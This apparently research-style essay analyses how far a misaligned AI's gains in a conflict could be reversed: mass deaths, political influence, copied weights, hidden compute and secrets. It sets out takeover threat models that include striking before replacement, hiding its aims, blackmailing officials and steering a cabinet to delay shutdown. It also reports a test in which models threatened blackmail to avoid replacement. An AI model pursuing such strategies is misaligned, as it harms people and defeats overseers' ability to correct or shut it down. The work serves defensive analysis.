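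Defenders can protect rare skills by training more people and having them work at different sites. They could also train AI systems to do the work, which Cotra expects companies to do anyway because it would be profitable. But once AI systems can do this work, a misaligned AI may no longer need human engineers.

### Losing a large part of the population

The Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, is an example of people dying while their equipment survives. It killed between 30% and 50% of the population in about five years but left buildings, tools and land untouched, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020).

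When the Black Death struck, crops were at first left in the fields and builders stopped work. In England, output per person fell by 6% between 1348 and 1349. The survivors then became better off because each had more land and tools to work with. *The Size of the Medieval Economy* (Broadberry, 2024) puts the gain in England at 30% per person and calls it immediate, which is hard to reconcile with the 6% fall unless most of the gain came in the next few years.

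For a country at war, total output matters more than output per person. The plague killed 46% of England's people in 1348–49, so even after the gain, the total was about 30% lower than before:

0.54 × 1.30 ≈ 0.70

The population took far longer to recover. England had about 4.81 million people in 1348 and only 2.5 million in 1377, after four epidemics. The plague kept returning, and by the 1430s the population was around 60% below its peak as a result. Our American Revolution's *The Population of England and Europe* gives a little over four million for 1601 and over five million for 1651, so England took 250 to 300 years to regain its 1348 population. *Pandemics and Cities* (2022), by the same team, found that cities elsewhere in Europe took up to two centuries on average, though ports and river towns grew faster.

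A modern population could grow back more quickly. If half the people die and the survivors increase by 2% a year, roughly the fastest the world's population has ever grown, the population returns to its old size in 35 years. That growth would restore only the number of people, and it would still come too late to matter in almost any conflict.

The economic comparison is less reassuring. Most medieval families grew food and could keep growing it after their neighbours died. A modern city depends on people in thousands of specialised jobs, many of them far away, so if many of those people died, output per person might fall and stay low.

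### How many deaths would lead to extinction?

*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (Rodriguez, 2020) examines whether humanity would die out within about a generation if its food, water, power and government systems failed. Its three cases start from a world of eight billion people.

| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
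|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her main reason for optimism is that very few people need to survive. She estimates that 100 to 1,000 could be enough to repopulate the Earth. Survivors could live on stored food for somewhere between a year and a decade while they learned to farm and fish, and over a billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves. The survivors would also live in scattered groups, and a drought that killed one group would leave most of the others alone. If eight million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is:

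0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She calls her work a first step and is unsure whether she has underestimated later disasters or whether groups would avoid one another out of fear.

The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', and she warns that it understates the danger if their fates are linked. This is a serious problem for applying it to an AI, because a hostile AI, unlike a drought, might search for the groups it missed, and whatever worked against one group could work against the rest. If each group's chance of dying out rose from 99% to 99.99%, the chance of losing all 800 would be about 92%. Her results are therefore much better evidence about surviving a disaster than about surviving a hostile AI.

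If humans went extinct, even the theft of a password would be irreversible, because nobody would be left to change it. AI systems on the defenders' side might keep running, but they would have no one to hand control back to. Humans would lose the conflict long before extinction, since a few hundred thousand people struggling to grow food could hardly retake a data centre. Whether those survivors died out might not affect who wins, but it would determine whether there are any later generations.

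### What an AI would gain and lose by killing

Killing people removes opponents and the staff who repair damage. If a third of the repair staff died and recovery slowed in proportion, the AI's share of the servers in the earlier example would settle at about 27% instead of 20%, which is a fairly small gain for that many deaths.

The gain could be much larger if defences failed suddenly. Levin argued in 2026 that societies keep deaths down until their hospitals, power grids and armies are overwhelmed, and that deaths then rise steeply. A full hospital can't treat the next patient, and a power company that has lost too many engineers can't restore the hospital's electricity.

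But mass killing would also expose the AI. A bank may overlook a theft for a weekend and a company may overlook an intruder for months, but people in a city notice hundreds of deaths within hours. Governments that had been arguing about whether the AI was dangerous would probably stop arguing and accept shutdowns they had considered too disruptive the day before.

It is less certain that the survivors would unite. England and France largely stopped fighting during the worst of the plague, but resumed serious campaigning in 1355. Many towns blamed Jews for the plague. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities before the Black Death, and Jedwab and colleagues report that people killed or drove out half of these communities during it. Survivors who don't know who is responsible may attack the wrong people. The players in RAND's exercise faced a similar danger when they had to respond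 to 26 deaths without knowing whether China or an AI had caused them. An AI that could hide its part in the deaths might therefore divide its opponents.

Two published guesses suggest how differently people weigh these incentives. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people would die on average. Together these give an expected death toll of about half of humanity:

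0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would find it harder to win without doing so. But it says an AI might also spare people to keep human allies for a while. Redwood describes its notes on this as low-effort and very speculative.

Levin puts the expected death toll after a takeover at 89% of humanity. He doubts that an AI could kill billions and then leave the rest alone, because people facing death would fight until they stopped the AI or it wiped them out. When he includes outcomes without a takeover, he gives only an 8% chance that a superintelligent AI would kill between 1% and 99% of humanity. His argument about resistance is good, but it applies less well to an AI that needs living workers, because that AI would have a strong reason to stop killing.

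### The people who keep an AI running

Today's AI systems couldn't survive without humans, who mine the raw materials, run the power stations and replace broken chips. In January 2026, Cotra proposed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence watching for the point at which this stops being true. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would eventually destroy itself too.

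Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance in the next 20. They disagree mostly about robots. Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist or will soon, and Cotra thinks they mainly need better AI to control them. Lee thinks their hands are too clumsy and they break down too often. He points to a company whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't.

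An AI's need for human workers would shrink well before it disappeared. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee expects that an AI would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because so many jobs are tied to a place. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that a robot can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Workers also need food, housing and doctors, so the AI would have to keep a large society alive if Lee is right, but perhaps only a small town if Cotra is.

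This dependence protects people only from an AI that understands it and cares about its own future. Levin warns that AI systems sometimes behave irrationally, and that a misaligned one might kill people even if doing so would badly harm it. Dependence also doesn't prevent a takeover, since an AI could pay, deceive or threaten the workers it needs.

If machines could run the whole economy, an AI could kill people without losing its workforce. It might also have less reason to kill them, because an AI that strong could probably win without doing so. Their survival would then depend largely on whether the AI cared about them at all. Redwood Research argues that an AI expanding its industry without limit would kill everyone as a side effect, for example by making the Earth too hot, unless it had some reason not to. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so even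 a very slight preference for keeping them alive could be enough. Redwood estimates a chance of around 70% that an AI would have such a preference and that it would be enough. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10–15%.

Automation would also deprive the defenders of a means of resistance without killing anyone. Technicians who learn that they are working for an AI can refuse to repair its machines, but a strike would no longer stop the AI once robots can do the repairs.

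## Can political influence gained by an AI be reversed?

An AI has political influence if it can change what voters, officials or governments decide. It could gain this influence by changing people's opinions, bribing or blackmailing individuals, making a government depend on it for everyday work, or obtaining formal authority, such as legal rights, control of an agency or command of armed forces. Defenders need a different remedy for each of these. The times in the table are rough guesses, counted from when defenders start to act.

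| Form of influence | Main remedy | Likely time | What could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed opinions | Waiting, counter-arguments | Weeks to months | A lasting decision made before the opinions fade |
| Bribed or blackmailed individuals | Exposure and dismissal | Days to months | Nobody finds out |
| Dependence for government work | Another supplier, or newly trained staff | Weeks with another supplier, years without | Nobody else can do the work |
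| Formal authority | Repeal or dismissal | Days to years | The AI controls whoever could revoke it |

### Changed opinions

An AI can change people's minds in a single conversation, but most of the change fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again.

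The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It seems to have won mostly by producing more words. Its replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

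The researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, the AI raised far more money for charity than canvassers did, but its effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

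An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, whereas the later study found about 14%. The two studies used different models and issues, but they suggest that a small part of the effect lasts much longer than the rest.

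All these participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew that somebody might try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. Some of its 3,160 participants were given a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

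The November 2026 US midterms also suggest that AI has had little effect on voters. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that campaigns spent more than $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the vote. Republicans sponsored most of them, and the Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Foreign governments' AI-assisted influence campaigns struggled to find an audience. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

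This evidence applies less well to an AI that people already talk to every day, because it wouldn't have to find an audience. The evidence also can't include successful campaigns that stayed secret. But if covert persuasion moves opinion by about a point in eight weeks, an AI would need a very close vote, or much more time, to gain much from it.

### Decisions that outlast the opinions behind them

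An AI trying to swing a vote only needs people's new opinions to last until they have voted. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments before the 2024 US election in which about one in 25 American participants changed their intended vote after a short chat. A third of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

Suppose the AI's preferred candidate is 80,000 votes behind. Every voter who switches to that candidate from the opponent narrows the gap by two, so the AI needs just over 40,000 switches. If one in 25 conversations switches a vote, that takes about a million conversations on the day before the election. A month earlier, it would take about three million, if changed votes fade as quickly as changed opinions. People don't always vote the way they tell researchers they will, so the real numbers could be much higher. But if the candidate wins, they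 may hold office for four years, long after most of the voters who switched have returned to their old opinions.

Courts can sometimes annul an election. Romania held the first round of a presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist who had polled below 5% only days earlier, came first with about 23% (Bădulescu and Colfer, *Romania’s 2024–2025 Presidential Election Crisis and Its Aftermath*). The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the authorities published intelligence reports about the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the vote, citing undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI. Intelligence agencies linked the interference to Russia, so this case involved people using AI rather than an AI pursuing its own aims.

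Romania voted again in May 2025. Georgescu could not stand, and Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won with 53.6% of the vote and took office on 26 May. The court had annulled the first result within 12 days of the original vote, but the new president took office 183 days after it. The outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, stayed on until he resigned in February 2025, and the president of the Senate then stood in until Dan took over.

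The annulment had political drawbacks. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, treats annulment as a last resort because voters must be able to trust that their vote is final. Under the Commission's test, as summarized in Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, a court should annul an election only if this does less harm than accepting the flawed result. Far-right groups in Romania called the annulment a coup. It also gave losing candidates a precedent for seeking annulments. After Dan's victory, the losing candidate, George Simion, asked the court to annul that election too, alleging interference by France and Moldova, but the court refused.

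The new vote didn't change many minds, either. Simion, a nationalist like Georgescu, won about 41% in the first round of the rerun, compared with about 37% for the two men combined in the annulled round. But voters didn't give up on elections. International IDEA's *Romania Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025* gives turnout of nearly 65% in the deciding round, up from less than 53% in the annulled one.

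### Bribery, blackmail and exposure

An AI could also influence a few officials instead of millions of voters. It could pay them, perhaps with stolen money, or threaten to reveal their secrets. In an artificial test that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced.

Employers can dismiss an official within a day of learning that the official is working for an AI, but discovery can take years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nearly nine years before his arrest in 1994. By then, the Soviet Union had executed several of the agents he betrayed. Dismissal ends the AI's influence over later decisions through that official, but any passwords the official handed over or shipments the official approved have to be dealt with separately.

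Influence gained through bribery and blackmail depends on secrecy, so exposure can destroy it quickly. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and filmed many of them taking the money. He could use the recordings to blackmail them. In September 2000 a cable channel broadcast a recording of him paying an opposition congressman. President Fujimori, whose government Montesinos had kept in power, announced new elections two days later and was out of office within ten weeks.

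Exposure is a form of devaluation. Defenders can also devalue a threat before anyone acts on it, by promising officials that they will keep their jobs if they report the threat. The officials' secrets may still come out, but the AI can no longer use them to control the officials. The promise has to be believable, because officials who expect to be fired anyway have little reason to come forward.

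An AI could exploit efforts to expose its influence by forging evidence that honest officials had taken its money. If investigators suspended every official implicated, the AI could remove its most capable opponents without bribing anyone, but if they ignored evidence of bribery, they would miss real bribes.

Exposing an AI's role does much less to undo persuasion. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no meaningful difference. More than 90% of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, so people seem to have judged the arguments by their content rather than by who wrote them.

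Warning people in advance may work better. In the 2026 study *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, some participants saw a general warning before talking to a persuasive AI, and in one experiment another group also learned what the AI was trying to achieve. As the title indicates, these warnings offered some protection. Defenders who discover a persuasion campaign early could therefore weaken the rest of it by warning people, but they can't expect that announcing the campaign will undo its effect on people it has already reached.

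### Dependence without a seizure

A government could discover that its AI was misaligned and still be unable to stop using it. Canada's government has had a similar problem with ordinary software. In 2016 it introduced a pay system called Phoenix, after cutting hundreds of experienced payroll staff's jobs. Phoenix paid many civil servants too much, too little or nothing. But the government had already retired the old system and lost much of its payroll expertise, so it spent years correcting errors while it looked for a replacement.

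The longer a government relies on an AI, the longer it takes to replace it with human staff. Suppose an agency has 1,000 caseworkers and stops hiring once an AI can do their work. If 8% leave each year, about 660 remain after five years and 430 after ten. If the agency can then add 100 trained caseworkers a year, it needs about three and a half years to restore its old staff after five years without hiring, and nearly six after ten. It might never manage this if everyone experienced enough to train new caseworkers has left.

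Another AI could take over the work much sooner, perhaps within weeks, if it was trustworthy and could read the agency's records. Dependence on one AI is therefore much easier to end than dependence on AI in general. A government can prepare by keeping a second supplier whose model comes from a different developer, and by letting that model handle some real cases so that the staff know it works.

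*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through dependence alone, without any AI seizing power. In its account, governments and companies serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People can strike, emigrate or refuse to obey.

If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, competition pushes each organisation to use it. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them, and a country that keeps human officers may fear a rival whose forces react faster. As wages shrink, governments raise more of their revenue from automated industry and have less reason to listen to workers. Companies that profit from automation can then use their wealth to influence the laws, and AI systems produce more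 of the news and entertainment that shape what people want. Each change makes the others easier. This could happen without anyone intending it, and people may be unable to identify a date when they lost control.

Gradual gains in political influence by an AI are hard to prevent because each step looks reversible. A ministry that automates its tax office could rehire the staff. But if it waits until the whole economy is automated, the people who want the change reversed may no longer have anything the government needs.

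A serious objection to this argument is that if AI systems do what their users want, people can ask them whether they are losing influence and how to prevent it. Voters and the legislators drafting laws to protect them would have excellent advisers. To lose their influence anyway, people would have to ignore good advice for decades or be unable to act on it together. They might be unable to act together, since each country might see the danger and still refuse to slow down before its rivals did. But good advisers could also help countries negotiate and check that others keep their promises, so disempowerment is far from inevitable if the AI systems are trustworthy.

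The objection is much weaker if the AI adviser is misaligned, because it would then benefit from the dependence it was supposed to warn about. It could recommend automating one more office each year and give a sensible reason every time.

The argument also depends on the process continuing long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such accounts combine the gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. The two might conflict, because training AI requires stable power grids, trade and investment. If automation caused mass unemployment and political unrest, AI progress might slow, giving people time to respond.

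### Formal authority and entrenchment

Formal authority is easy to revoke if the AI has no say in the revocation. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but a decree made Rama responsible for it. A government could end an arrangement like that in a day. A law that let AI systems own property and sue in court would take longer to repeal, and a constitutional right would take even longer to remove.

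Influence becomes entrenched when its holder controls the bodies that could take it away. Suppose that removing an AI from an agency requires a vote in parliament, the president's signature and a court's approval, and that each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The removal succeeds about half the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

If the AI has enough influence over the court to reduce its chance of agreeing to 5%, the removal almost always fails:

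0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 ≈ 3%

If any one of the three bodies can remove the AI alone, the same influence helps it much less, lowering the chance of removal only from about 99% to 96%. The AI would have to control all three to protect itself. Peru's television stations were a similar check. Montesinos had paid most of the large ones, but he needed every station to keep quiet.

Poland shows how a party's entrenchment can outlast its election defeat. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the Law and Justice party, after winning power in 2015, refused to recognise judges whom the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, and installed loyalists in their place. After the party lost power in 2023, the Tribunal obstructed the new government's reforms, including an attempt to make public broadcasting less political. President Duda, an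 ally of the defeated party, used his veto and the Tribunal's authority against bills to reform the Tribunal itself.

Bianchi and colleagues point out that reformers in this position move slowly if they follow the rules, and the loyalists can block them. Breaking the rules to remove the loyalists quickly weakens the law the reformers are trying to restore, and the next government may break the rules too.

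An AI that prepared the evidence used by auditors, judges and ministers could influence all of them without appointing any judges or holding any office. Defenders could limit this influence by ensuring that at least one body with the power to remove the AI gathers its own information and uses no AI from the same developer.

### How often countries recover

The fullest record of countries recovering from a captured government comes from V-Dem, a research institute that scores how democratic each country is. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, to find countries whose score fell by at least 0.10 and then began a rise of at least 0.10 within five years of the end of the fall. It counts a country as restored if its score ended within 0.10 of its level before the fall.

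The version published in 2025, *When autocratization is reversed*, counts 102 such reversals between 1900 and 2023. These make up 52% of all the declines, and 73% of those in the last 30 years. In 90% of the reversals, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. The share of all declines that ended in a full recovery was therefore just under half:

0.52 × 0.90 ≈ 47%

The 2024 version's reversal rate of 48% excludes 40 declines that were still under way. If none of them had reversed, including them would have lowered the rate to 40%. According to Bianchi and colleagues, just over half of the cases that V-Dem classes as returning to roughly their earlier level started and ended as non-democracies.

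Recoveries may not last, either. Bianchi and colleagues found that nearly 90% of countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 failed to keep their regained level for five years, whereas about 82% of those that returned before 1994 had kept it. Of 25 countries where democracy had declined, Somer and McCoy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), found only one, Sri Lanka, with a recovery of more than five years, though some of the others had started recovering too recently to qualify. Researchers disagree even about Sri Lanka, which Bianchi and colleagues use as an example of failed reforms.

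Even a successful reversal is slow. Nord and Lindberg, in a 2025 policy brief for V-Dem, report that countries typically turned a democratic decline around about five years after it began, which is far too late in a conflict lasting months. They found that no democracy had regained its former level after declining for more than ten years, except possibly Bolivia, whose outcome was still unknown. Long dictatorships can still end. Chile became a democracy again after 17 years under Augusto Pinochet, but Nord and colleagues treat his government as a durable regime rather than the first half of a reversal.

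### A ruler that does not age or die

Human autocrats eventually die, whereas an AI could remain in power indefinitely. Jones and Olken found in their study of assassinations that an autocrat's death makes a move to democracy more likely. But if most reversals come within about five years, few can depend on the ruler growing old. Nord and Lindberg credit the reversals to independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions and mass protests. These could also work against an AI, unless it had taken control of them.

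The fact that an AI does not age would matter more once it was entrenched. The best comparison may then be a ruling party, which can also outlive its leaders. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party changed presidents every six years but held the presidency for 71 years, until it lost the 2000 election.

Even that party needed soldiers to follow its orders and officials to carry out its policies, and some of its own politicians eventually joined the opposition. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd can lose power within hours. If copies of one AI ran the ministries and controlled armed robots, there might be nobody whose refusal could threaten its power. This difference between an AI and a human ruler matters much more than lifespan, and it makes the historical recovery rate a poor guide to the chance of recovering from a fully automated government.

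An AI without such machines would have to govern through people. It might need a human president to sign its laws, and that president could grow old, change sides or lose an election. Like an escaped copy, the AI would also become outdated, and defenders could use newer models to find out what it was doing or to replace it in government work. An AI with influence over a government would therefore have a strong reason to try to control the rules on AI development, so it could delay or ban the models most likely to expose it.

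## Which gains would make the first move decisive?

An AI could make a gain that nobody can ever undo and still lose the conflict. The argument that its first move might settle the outcome needs three premises:

1. The AI can choose when and where to strike first.
2. Some of its gains would last longer than the conflict.
3. Those gains would compound, or they would disable the defenders.

If all three are true, an opening success could leave the defenders with no way to win, however well they responded afterwards.

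The most extreme success of this kind is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* describes it as a position strong enough for complete world domination. The strength required depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about competition between countries, adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

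The defenders can lose long before an AI gets that far, because disruption alone can take control away from people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. For example, a country that can't run its railways may still be able to feed its people.

### How much is the initiative worth?

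An AI that hides its aims can almost always move first, because defenders don't attack a system they trust. But it can't wait forever, because developers regularly retire old models and could shut down a misaligned one without ever suspecting it.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an AI that can either accept the risk of shutdown or confront humans to remove that risk. Its best choice depends on the chance of shutdown, what it would lose by confronting humans, and how much it values the future. In this model, a misaligned AI almost always does best to confront humans at some point. This result is about the AI's incentives and doesn't show that the AI would win.

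The AI also has to decide when to strike. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in six months, but each month there is a 10% chance that its developer replaces it. If it waits, its overall chance is:

0.9⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 32%

If the AI has a 15% chance of being replaced each month, waiting gives it only about a 23% chance, so it does better to strike immediately. Developers who replace models quickly may therefore provoke earlier but weaker attacks.

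Preparing a surprise also has disadvantages. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, argues that states hide their strength and their grievances when they expect to gain by moving first. By late November 1950, China had secretly moved 300,000 troops into North Korea, while Douglas MacArthur, the commander of the United Nations forces, thought there were at most 71,000. The surprise worked, and China defeated his badly placed army. But the troops MacArthur didn't know about couldn't deter him from advancing. An AI planning a surprise likewise has to look harmless. It can't openly collect chips or use its strength to bargain, and it has to keep doing useful work for the people it plans to attack.

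### Permanent gains that win nothing, and temporary ones that win

If an AI publishes an engineer's diary, the leak is irreversible because nobody can make the readers forget it. But the leak doesn't help the AI win anything.

On the other hand, a loss that defenders could easily repair later can decide a short conflict. On the first day of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own 197, according to figures in Van Evera. Egypt started the day with almost twice as many aircraft as Israel and ended it with fewer, 131 to 178. The Soviet Union later sent Egypt replacements, but the war was over in six days.

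Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 was also a successful surprise, yet Japan lost the war. Japanese naval planners estimated that Japan had 320,000 tons of warships under construction, compared with 900,000 tons for the United States. They expected their fleet to fall from 70% of the American fleet's size in late 1941 to 30% in 1944. The attack damaged ships but left the American shipyards intact, and the war lasted long enough for the ships they built to affect the outcome.

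Japan attacked partly because it expected to be weaker later. An escaped copy of a model would have the same reason to act early, since its lead over newer models shrinks every month. But Van Evera judges that many, perhaps most, wars started to avoid decline ended in disaster for the state that started them, although Israel did well in 1967 and Japan did well against Russia in 1904.

### Gains that help win further gains

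Van Evera calls a resource cumulative if holding it helps its owner protect or acquire other resources. When Germany invaded France in 1940, for example, three of its ten tank divisions used vehicles it had taken from Czechoslovakia. A resource is a "millstone" if holding it uses up more resources than it contributes, like a province that takes more soldiers to police than it can support.

Conquerors usually get less from a resource than its previous owner did, a difference that Van Evera calls the transfer discount. During the Second World War, Germany extracted about 33% of prewar national income from its main conquests in western and central Europe, after the costs of occupation, while it mobilised about 52% at home for the war. The discount is often large because conquered people resist. Van Evera adds that it has probably grown, because modern economies depend on computers and the free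 exchange of information, which a conqueror would have to restrict to prevent an uprising. He concludes that governments have usually overestimated how cumulative resources are.

That conclusion applies to some of an AI's gains more than others. A copied model works as well for the thief as for the developer, so its transfer discount is zero. A hijacked chip also works just as well for its new user, but the AI may have to leave most of the chip's capacity unused so that the owner doesn't notice. This discount disappears once the AI has chips that nobody else is watching. A factory or a ministry is different because it still needs people who are willing to work there.

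An AI's gains could also weaken it. If it took over a hospital's computers, it might gain a little computing power but alarm governments around the world. Van Evera notes that conquests can weaken the conqueror if they lead other states to unite against it.

### When a head start grows

In the constant-rate model from earlier, a head start fades because neither side gets stronger by holding more servers. If holding servers does make a side stronger, the head start may grow instead.

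Let S be the AI's share of the contested assets, and suppose that each side's strength rises with the square of its share. A side that doubles its holdings then becomes four times as strong, perhaps because the machines can work together. The AI seizes assets at a rate that depends on its strength and on how much is left to take, which gives aS²(1 − S). The defenders recover assets in the same way, at r(1 − S)²S. The difference is:

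dS/dt = S(1 − S)[aS − r(1 − S)]

The AI's share stays the same if it is exactly r/(a + r). Above that threshold, the share grows until the AI has practically everything, and below it, the defenders win. The threshold is 50% if both sides are equally effective (a = r) and 25% if the AI is three times as effective (a = 3r).

Small differences at the start can therefore decide the outcome. With a and r both at 0.4 per day, an AI that starts with 45% of the assets falls to 10% in about 13 days, while one that starts with 55% rises to 90%.

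The threshold exists because strength rises with the square of holdings. If strength rose only in proportion to holdings, the more effective side would win from any starting position, and a first strike would only change how long this took.

In the model, a temporary loss can also do permanent damage. Suppose an attack on communications stops the defenders from recovering anything for two weeks, after which they are as effective as before. An AI that held 20% of the assets at the start would hold 67% at the end, well above the threshold, and restoring communications would come too late. An AI that started with 10% would reach only 19%, and the defenders would then push it back.

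These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how an AI's strength would depend on its holdings, and a single share can't properly represent chips, officials and power stations at once.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a more detailed model of two competing economies, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months in advanced AI. The lead faded in about a fifth of the thousands of simulated runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times its rival's within 20 years, and nearly all of these runs involved AI that speeds up its own improvement.

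In some runs, the weaker economy made a strong effort to restrict the leader's chips and supplies once the leader had five times its income. This late response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it. Defenders would therefore have much more reason to act early against an AI that can improve itself.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew the self-improvement parameter evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-improving AI by assumption. In both economies, AI also does what its owners want, and the extreme gaps take years to develop. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the mechanism can work than of how likely it is in a conflict with a misaligned AI.

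### The seven gains compared

The table gives typical cases, and most of the recovery times assume that the defenders know about the loss and can act.

| Gain | Does the AI keep it? | Does the defenders' loss last? | Compounding? | Disabling? | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of its weights | Yes, but their lead shrinks | Yes, they can't be sure of controlling every copy | Yes, with machines to run on | No | Three to ten months for other models to catch up; deletion is never certain |
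| Secrets | Facts and designs, but not cancelled keys | Permanently for facts, briefly for keys | Yes, if they open other systems | If they include keys to monitoring or shutdown systems | Minutes for a known key, never for a fact |
| Compute | Only while it stays hidden or protected | Until the owner retakes the machines | Yes | Rarely | Minutes to months, or longer abroad |
| Money | Often, if nobody can freeze it | The victim can recover while the defenders as a group stay poorer | Yes, if somebody will sell to the AI | Rarely | Hours to months, or never |
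| Destroyed hardware | There is nothing to keep | Until somebody replaces it | No | Yes, for power, communications or data centres | Days to several years |
| Human deaths | There is nothing to keep | Permanently | No | If nobody else can do the work | Never for the person, hours to decades for the work |
| Political influence | If it controls whoever could remove it | Until people remove it | Yes | If it covers the response to the AI | Days to years, or never |

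Compute and money can compound quickly, but defenders have a realistic chance of taking back some of both. Copied weights are unusually dangerous because they are permanent and also compound, although copying them doesn't stop defenders from responding.

Political influence is the only gain that could provide everything a decisive first move requires at once. But it depends on others continuing to obey, and it is the slowest gain to build unless the AI needs to influence only a few people.

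### Combinations

Copied weights and hidden compute are far more dangerous together than apart, because the AI needs both to run. An AI with both can work, earn money and make more copies on machines that nobody knows to switch off. Even if defenders find most of the copies, the ones still hidden can replace them elsewhere.

The other especially dangerous combination is political authority and control of the response. Suppose a country's cabinet has to approve any large shutdown and relies on the misaligned AI's analysis. If the AI persuades the cabinet to wait two weeks for more evidence, the delay can do as much harm as a two-week failure of communications. The AI doesn't have to cut a cable or reveal itself, and the ministers may believe they are being careful.

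Stolen secrets could make an AI's attacks more effective. An AI with a list of spare transformers could destroy the spares first. If it knew the names of the only three engineers who can restart a power grid, it could threaten them or lock them out of their accounts, and might not need to damage much equipment.

Some gains would undermine others, though. An AI that relies on political influence needs people to trust it, so it could lose that influence in a day if it openly killed anyone. Destroying the power grid could also cut power to its hidden chips. Large thefts attract investigators to accounts that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for months. An AI therefore couldn't make all seven gains at once, and the order in which it pursued them would matter.

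### The same attack, noticed after an hour and after a month

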